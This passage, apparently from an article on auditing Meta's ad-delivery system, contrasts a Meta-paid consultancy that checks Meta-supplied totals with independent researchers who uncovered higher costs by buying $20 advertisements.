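That defence is sound as long as outsiders get enough information to check the work or can run a test themselves. The official reviewer of Meta's system is a consultancy that Meta pays. It recalculates variance from totals that Meta supplies, places no advertisements of its own, and receives no information about costs. Imana and colleagues found the higher costs by buying advertisements for $20 each.
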